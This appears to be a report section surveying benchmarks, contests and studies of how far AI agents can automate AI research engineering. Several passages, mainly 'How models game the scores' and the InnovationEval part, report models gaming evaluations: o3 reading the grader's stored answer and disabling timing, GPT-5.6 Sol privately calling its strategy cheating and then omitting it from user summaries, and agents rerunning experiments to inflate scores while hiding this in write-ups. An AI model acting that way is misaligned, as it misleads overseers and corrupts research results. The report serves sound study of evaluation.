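AI had done well in these contests by 2025, though not as well as at ICPC. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025. OpenAI's second place in the final fits the idea that AI masters exact problems before open-ended ones, but it is weak evidence because only one human beat the model.

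### What people made of the medals

Google DeepMind drew the most direct link to engineering. Lin and Cheng argue that ICPC contestants must understand a complex problem, plan a solution in several steps and implement it flawlessly, and that these "are the same skills needed in many scientific and engineering fields". They expected much smarter coding assistants to help with increasingly complex engineering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2025), called the ICPC result a milestone at the end of two months of contest successes. Neither company said when AI would automate research engineering, and Google presented its system as a collaborator for programmers.

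People who run contests were more cautious. Tan Sun Teck, the IOI's president, told Raxmatullayeva that people without a foundation in programming would not be able to use AI as a tool. Giorgio Audrito, the leader of the Italian team, said that guiding and revising AI's work still required programming experience. Both were talking about programmers in general, not AI research, and people who run programming contests have an interest in saying that programming is worth learning. Tan's reasons still bear on the wider dispute, because he wants schools to teach students to turn real-world problems into computational ones, and contest organizers do that step before a contestant or an AI sees the problem.

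Xu expected AI to write much of the code and leave people more time to think. The 2026 AtCoder result casts some doubt on that split. Psyho described the algorithm division's problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to code, and OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as many points as the best human.

Scores from autumn 2025 support the sceptics. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 alone solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, as many as the winning student team. When Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro the same month, no model scored above 23.3% on its public tasks. Even with the benchmark's broken tasks excluded, the best model had solved only about a third. The contrast is weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which is easier and partly leaked, and where the top score was already about 75%. The contest systems could also make several attempts and use a lot of computing power, so the comparison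 probably overstates the gap between contest programming and software engineering skills.

The gap did not last, and within eight months the top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. Someone who had taken the medals as an early sign of broader engineering skill would have been right about this benchmark. But SWE-bench Pro, like the contests, has written goals and automatic tests, so the rise doesn't show how quickly agents can learn to handle expensive experiments and noisy results.

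## Tests built from research engineering tasks

Several benchmarks take their tasks from AI research, such as training a small model, finding the bug in an experiment or reproducing a published result. These tasks are closer to research engineering than bug reports or contest problems, because an agent often has to run experiments on real chips and decide what to try next. In 2024, human experts given a full working day did slightly better than the best agents. By 2026, agents were ahead on some of these tests, and an Anthropic model had made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast. In almost every case, though, someone else had chosen the goal and written a program to score the result.

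### RE-Bench

METR designed RE-Bench to compare agents with people on the same seven tasks (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). In two of them, the agent has to speed up existing code, which is a script that fine-tunes a model in one task and a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip, in the other. In three more, it has to reduce the error of a model or a prediction. In one of these three, the agent gets a language model whose table for turning words into numbers has been scrambled, and has to restore as much of the model's ability as it can. In the sixth task, the agent trains a small model to answer questions, and in the seventh, it writes a program that helps an older model solve contest problems.

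Each task comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution by the designers, which scores 1. Scores can go above 1. Where the aim is speed, RE-Bench uses logarithms, so that halving the running time always earns the same number of points:

score = log(starting time ÷ new time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ reference time)

In the fine-tuning task, the starting script takes about 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94. A script that took 168 seconds would score 0.5.

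METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. METR divided the longer budgets into separate attempts and kept the best result, so nobody worked for 32 hours without a break.

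The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but extra time helped them less. A person may spend the first two hours reading the code without producing any results, then use what they learned for the rest of the day. In 2024 the agents were much worse than people at using what they had learned earlier in a task.

Later models beat the reference solutions. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 relative to humans, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the fine-tuning script's runtime to 47 seconds, half that of the reference solution, which is a score of about 1.6 by the formula above. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety and Security Report* (2026) uses a much larger version of RE-Bench, with 74 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

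### Data competitions and published papers

MLE-bench tests whether an agent can build a good predictive model. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI assembled it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In one, the agent has to build a model that recognizes skin cancer in photographs. The best system at launch, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

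OpenAI has since replaced many of the problems. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. It keeps the most informative of the old competitions and adds new ones from 2025 and 2026, including a challenge to build a "virtual cell". OpenAI now ranks each new solution within a range of strong AI solutions, which it generates beforehand using extra computing power. Scores therefore no longer show how a model would do against people. Even with these changes, the new version is closer to saturation than the old one.

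The other two benchmarks start from published research. In PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, an agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write all the code to replicate it, without seeing the original code. An AI judge marks the result against a detailed checklist that the researchers wrote with the papers' authors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the top score at launch, 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends this kind of test to other scientific disciplines.

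CORE-Bench is less demanding, because the agent gets the paper's code and data and only has to get the code running and report the results. Old research code often fails on a new computer, so the benchmark mostly tests the ability to install software and fix errors. The best agent managed 21% of the hardest tasks when Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues released the benchmark in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models had saturated it fifteen months later. Kapoor declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% and a manual check raised that to 95%, because the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong.

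Reproducing a result is useful practice for research engineering, where a new experiment often starts from somebody else's code. It is also an unusually well-defined job, because an agent can check its result against the one in the paper. An engineer running a new experiment has no published number to compare with.

### A 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimization task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

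Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems right for this task. The human figure is only a point of comparison, since a person with a month might get much further than 4. But few labs would have an expert spend a month on a job like this if an agent could do it better.

The apparent size of the gain depends partly on the scoring method. OpenAI has a similar test, NanoGPT, in which an agent with one advanced chip tries to shorten the training of a small language model. OpenAI scores it by the share of the original training time the agent saves. RE-Bench would score it on a logarithmic scale. The table applies both methods to Anthropic's figures, using the human speedup of 4 as the reference for the RE-Bench formula.

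| Speedup | Share of running time saved | Score by RE-Bench's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Claude Opus 4) | 67% | 0.79 |
| 4 times (skilled human) | 75% | 1.00 |
| 52 times (Claude Mythos Preview) | 98% | 2.85 |

All three columns describe the same results. If the original code took 520 seconds, the human's version would take 130 and Mythos Preview's would take 10. A lab that has to run the code thousands of times would care most about the ratio, because it determines how many runs the lab can do on the same chips. Someone who runs the code once would save two minutes by using the model's version instead of the human's.

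The speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code is. On OpenAI's NanoGPT test, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which works out to a speedup of about 3.6. A model can reach a speedup of 52 only if the starting code leaves that much room for improvement. Code that trains production models probably leaves much less, because wasted time there costs a lot of money and engineers have spent years tuning it.

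An agent that makes code run 52 times as fast may raise an engineer's output by much less. If an engineer spends a tenth of the week speeding up code and an agent takes over that work completely, the engineer gains half a day, enough to do about 11% more of everything else. The faster code may also let experiments finish sooner, but someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had multiplied their own output by about 4, and Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat too high.

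As in a programming contest, a failed attempt also takes little time, because the model being trained is small. An agent can therefore try many ideas and learn from how long each run took. Anthropic limits its own conclusion to "optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment" and says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI built a wider set of tests for GPT-5.6, the family of models it released in July 2026, because one of its older tests was nearly saturated and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. The set includes NanoGPT, MLE-Bench Revised and three new tests, on debugging, kernels and post-training.

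The debugging test comes closest to the work that SWE-bench leaves out. It consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover a problem that researchers had found in a real experiment, either misbehaviour or a badly made training environment, without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, since it requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the bugs.

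In the kernel test, the model has to learn about OpenAI's own hardware from reference materials and write fast code for it. Sol performed strongly, which suggests that a model can pick up at least some of a frontier lab's specialized knowledge from documents. Lifland and Jurkovic listed that knowledge as one of the gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder.

The post-training test, PostTrainBench Lite, gives an agent a small pretrained model, one chip and five hours to improve the model's performance on a benchmark such as school mathematics. The agent chooses the training data and the method. OpenAI scores the result against a version of the same model that has already had professional post-training:

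score = (agent's result − untrained result) ÷ (professional result − untrained result)

If the model gets 20% of the questions right at first, and the professionals' version gets 60%, an agent that gets the model to 50% scores 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1, so the test can show that an agent has caught up with the professionals but not that it has passed them.

Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at preparing data and at finishing experiments in time. But it often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and it could not reliably design a full training recipe for different models and goals. With more time to reason, models sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI describes as a poor research decision that also hurts performance. These failures of experimental judgement occurred even with a fixed goal and a five-hour budget.

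OpenAI also reports an overall self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.9%. The Decoder describes the index as covering debugging, kernels, training recipes, machine-learning experiments and improving another model, which matches these five tests. The 16.2-point rise shows clear progress between the two models. The scores themselves are harder to interpret because the tests measure different things, such as the share of running time saved and a rank among AI solutions, so Sol's score is not the percentage of AI research it can do. A perfect score is impossible because full marks on NanoGPT would require training a model in no time.

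OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level of self-improvement ability in its safety framework. It also noted that the NanoGPT test does not measure whether a model could design and operate a training run at the scale of OpenAI's real products.

### How models game the scores

A program that scores an agent's work can check only what its designers thought of. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described how OpenAI's o3 cheated on a task to write a fast kernel. The scoring program had already calculated the right answer to check the kernel against, and the model found that answer in the computer's memory and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing so that its code would appear to run faster. METR found cheating of this kind in about 30% of o3's attempts at RE-Bench, compared with less than 1% on a broader set of software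 tasks. The model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which probably made cheating easier.

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make a time horizon estimate unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated unusually often, and its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures (its usual rule), above 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it left them out. The 71-hour estimate had a very wide confidence interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because too few long tasks remained. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

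None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so a failing mark can understate its ability. A passing mark would credit it for work it didn't do. METR still said that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

OpenAI thinks the cheating may come from training that makes models more persistent and better at following instructions. A model trained to persist may resort to methods its instructions forbid. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this behavior more directly with ImpossibleMLEBench, in which agents get machine-learning tasks and instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get around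 the checks it expected. It often called its strategy cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out of its summary for the user.

Evaluators can respond with better checks. In PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI uses an AI judge to look for forbidden strategies, such as training on the test questions, and gives attempts that use them a score of 0. But in real research a false result can do more damage than a wasted attempt, because a lab may base its next experiments on a large improvement that an agent got by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. Labs would therefore have to spend some of the time that agents save on checking the agents' work.

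### METR's November 2026 update

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on an enlarged set of tasks, including longer ones and some that require judgement. They also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The main measure is still the time horizon, which METR finds by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is:

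chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task.

To find *h*, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results almost as well as one of 60. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave this as a reason to distrust the latest estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra pointed out that the old set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For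 Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

Adding longer tasks deals with part of this problem, but timing experts on a two-week task is slow and expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of human time. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

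Growth remained rapid on the enlarged set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

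In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such numbers depend on METR's method. The analysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

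The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned whether the same proportional increase in human task time always makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart may have been easier than it looks, which matters when extending the line to predict a date. Recent progress is no less impressive, because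 leading models' horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago.

### Tasks without an automatic score

The tasks behind the time horizon are self-contained and well specified, and METR acknowledges that most real work is not. This makes the new tasks that require judgement the most interesting part of the update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

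The first of these is a real research engineering task, since building evaluations is part of the job. A model could quickly write evaluation code that runs without errors, but the evaluation would be useless if it measured the wrong thing. Kapoor said that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him and that much more work was needed to understand it. Such tests are slow to mark, experts may disagree, and two tasks are too few to tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or just started from further behind.

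Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general AI capabilities. Epoch AI's staff study AI rather than train frontier models, so the tasks are only a rough guide to research engineering. Still, these are some of the newest models available, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with a week-long time horizon can take over a week of someone's job.

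Figures from the labs point the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based lengths from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rather than from direct measurements by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But error in that estimate is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself, and messier tasks are an obvious possible reason for it.

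## Tests of complete research projects and research judgment

A research project takes more than completing a series of well-defined tasks. Someone has to come up with an idea, test it, work out whether a bad result comes from the idea or the code, and decide whether to continue. In 2026 several groups gave agents whole projects. On one project the agents far outscored human researchers, and on others they failed outright. Other groups tested single research decisions, such as what to try next.

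### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a discovery that human researchers have made but that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Labs would use it in post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned to predict text.

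Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about 16 days on eight GPUs. It blocked internet access so they could not look up the paper. Each agent had to devise a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, write the code, run experiments, analyze the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's.

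On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing technique, but it made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had access to. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that fell outside the task. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless presented their work as a success. When they struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training and kept the better results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this can make a useless method look good. For example, if identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. Both agents recognized in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"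 (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both agents also barely acknowledged the existing work behind their methods.

Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

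Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both generating ideas and executing them. The trouble with execution matters more for when AI will automate research engineering, because Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder includes implementing experiments but not coming up with them. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to invent SDPO, but it would have a harder time doing so if it couldn't get SDPO to work from a description.

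A single target paper can't show how agents would do across AI research. SDPO may be unusually hard to discover or implement, and agents might do better at, say, finding ways to filter training data. Epoch AI also chose a method that had already worked, while most research ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same instructions and chips might not have matched SDPO either. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's result may understate what the company's own staff can get from their models.

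### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

Six months earlier, Anthropic had reported a much better result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face a larger-scale version of this problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers used two small open models, a weak "teacher" with about half a billion parameters and a strong "student" with 4 billion. In the main version of the task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The student learned only from the teacher's answers, many of which were wrong. As in PostTrainBench Lite, a method's score is the share of a performance gap that it closes. Here the gap is between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers.

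Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A student trained with a method that closes 23% of this gap would be right 64.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a method that closes 97%.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over from there. Each worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit answers for scoring any number of times. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97% of the gap. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

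The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had unlimited scoring, so they could work out some of the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. In a version of the task about judging whether code was correct, they ran the code, which made the teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the test.

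The agents' best method also worked on data they had not used to develop it, so cheating doesn't explain the whole result. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the method closed 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, which was still twice the human baseline. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

Results on a production-scale model were worse. Another of the agents' leading methods had closed 78% of the gap on the small models. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, performance rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect that they set it up badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. One attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't scale up. But the agents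 had worked only with small models, and the hard work of using their discovery at a frontier lab remained to be done.

Besides choosing the problem and building the scoring system, people gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score.

### Why the two results differ

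The gap between the two studies can't be due to better models, because Claude Opus 4.6 is older and less capable than either of the models first tested on InnovationEval. The studies used very different tasks and compared the models with very different human results.

| | Weak-to-strong project | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, with different starting directions | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working separately |
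| Budget | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | 3,000 GPU-hours each |
| Starting point | Methods that closed at most 23% of the gap | A strong existing technique |
| Human result for comparison | A week spent tuning known methods | A successful new method from a published paper |
| Best result | 97% of the gap, about four times the human result | 15% of the human gain, after adjustments |

The human result was much easier to beat in Anthropic's project than in InnovationEval. People had spent only a week tuning the existing methods, which closed less than a quarter of the gap. In InnovationEval, the agents had to improve on a technique that was already strong, and Epoch AI compared them with people who had done so.

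Failed attempts also wasted little time in Anthropic's project. Each training run took less than two hours and agents could get a score at any time, so nine agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Wen and colleagues suggest that on such a problem, trying many different ideas may work as well as having good judgement about which to try. That seems plausible when an attempt takes two hours on a small model, but much less so for large training runs, because a lab can make only a few attempts.

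Epoch AI was also stricter in that it excluded gains from lucky reruns. Wen and colleagues let agents keep submitting and relied on later tests with new data to show which methods really worked.

Some of the problems labs work on resemble Anthropic's: results can be scored quickly and reliably, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Wen and colleagues argue that automating research on such problems is already practical and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good evaluations. If they are right, much of the work left for people would be work that models still do badly, since METR had models design evaluations and found none of them useful.

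### Research questions without a score

InnovationEval and the weak-to-strong project both gave agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data of an unexpected kind. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented chips to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

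The agents handled all of the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

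The research went wrong early, although the reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial ideas. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticized the design of the experiments, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for scaling up its experiments.

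Both here and in InnovationEval, agents could run experiments but misjudged how much a failed one proves. After a few bad results, Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that is known to work, much as Opus 4.8 gave up on its best hypotheses. The two results therefore conflict less than they first seem to, although in InnovationEval even models that knew the right idea couldn't execute it. Research engineering takes the same judgement, because an engineer whose new training method performs badly has to decide whether to drop it or keep looking for a bug.

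Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them more critical. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, and the agents left some of their budget unspent, so a larger one probably would not have made the papers good enough to accept.

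The AI Scientist, a system developed by Sakana AI and several universities, did better against a lower standard. It generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team selected the system's most promising work at each stage and submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three averaged 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Passing a fairly lenient review with one paper in three is a real achievement for a system built on older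 models, but it is little evidence of whether AI can produce research that a frontier lab would use.

Agents' solutions are also rarely original, even when they are effective. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, each the best of three attempts. In 44% of them, the agent combined several established techniques, and only three solutions (1.2%) were novel. Another 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. The lack of originality may not hold labs back much, because a lot of human research also combines known techniques. It would matter more if further progress depended on new techniques.

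### Choosing the next step

A failed project doesn't show which of its many decisions caused the failure. Anthropic tested individual decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

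Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could easily shift either figure by about 4 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, which made the human choice easier to beat. The results therefore do not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a baseline for comparing models.

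It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of comparisons when researchers were going astray and 20% when they weren't would win more than half overall only if researchers were going astray in over two thirds of them. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are, but experienced researchers presumably don't take them that often.

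The judging is also weak because the outcome of the human's step was known, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion to see where it led. A plausible alternative to a known mistake can look good to a judge even if it would have wasted just as much time. The test is better evidence that AI could help researchers notice when they are going wrong than that it could run the investigation alone.

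### Judging research proposals

Choosing a whole project is a larger decision than choosing the next step, and it is harder to grade. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* then tested whether models preferred the higher-rated proposal in 92 pairs where one had scored clearly higher. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although they are among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

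Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. This is high partly because they selected pairs that people felt strongly about. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The models' scores are also uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank them. On the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which suggests that its judgement is better than the overall figure implies.

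Other attempts to measure research taste have given mixed results. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a poor measure of a project's value. P-Zero Research used tasks with checkable answers, and in its preliminary results Opus 5 did as well as expert humans.

Opus 5 may therefore have good judgement about research that a computer can score and poor judgement about other research, as one would expect from the way labs train models. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right.

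## Experiments and field studies of how much AI speeds up developers

Benchmarks and contests usually test an AI working alone, but at software companies and AI labs an engineer usually directs the agents and checks their work. Researchers have tried to measure how much AI speeds up these developers, using randomized trials, surveys and records of developers' output. The best-known trial, from early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Later studies mostly found gains, with estimates ranging from a few percent to nearly threefold depending on what the researchers counted.

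### METR's trial of early 2025

Earlier experiments found that AI helped programmers work considerably faster, but they used artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

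The developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and each task took two hours on average. Before starting a task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. If so, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, developers could not look more productive by splitting their work into more pieces or writing longer code.

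METR defined the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought AI cut the time to 80 minutes when it actually raised it to 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.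 But they misjudged AI's effect, which is easy to do because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

METR looked into 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle.

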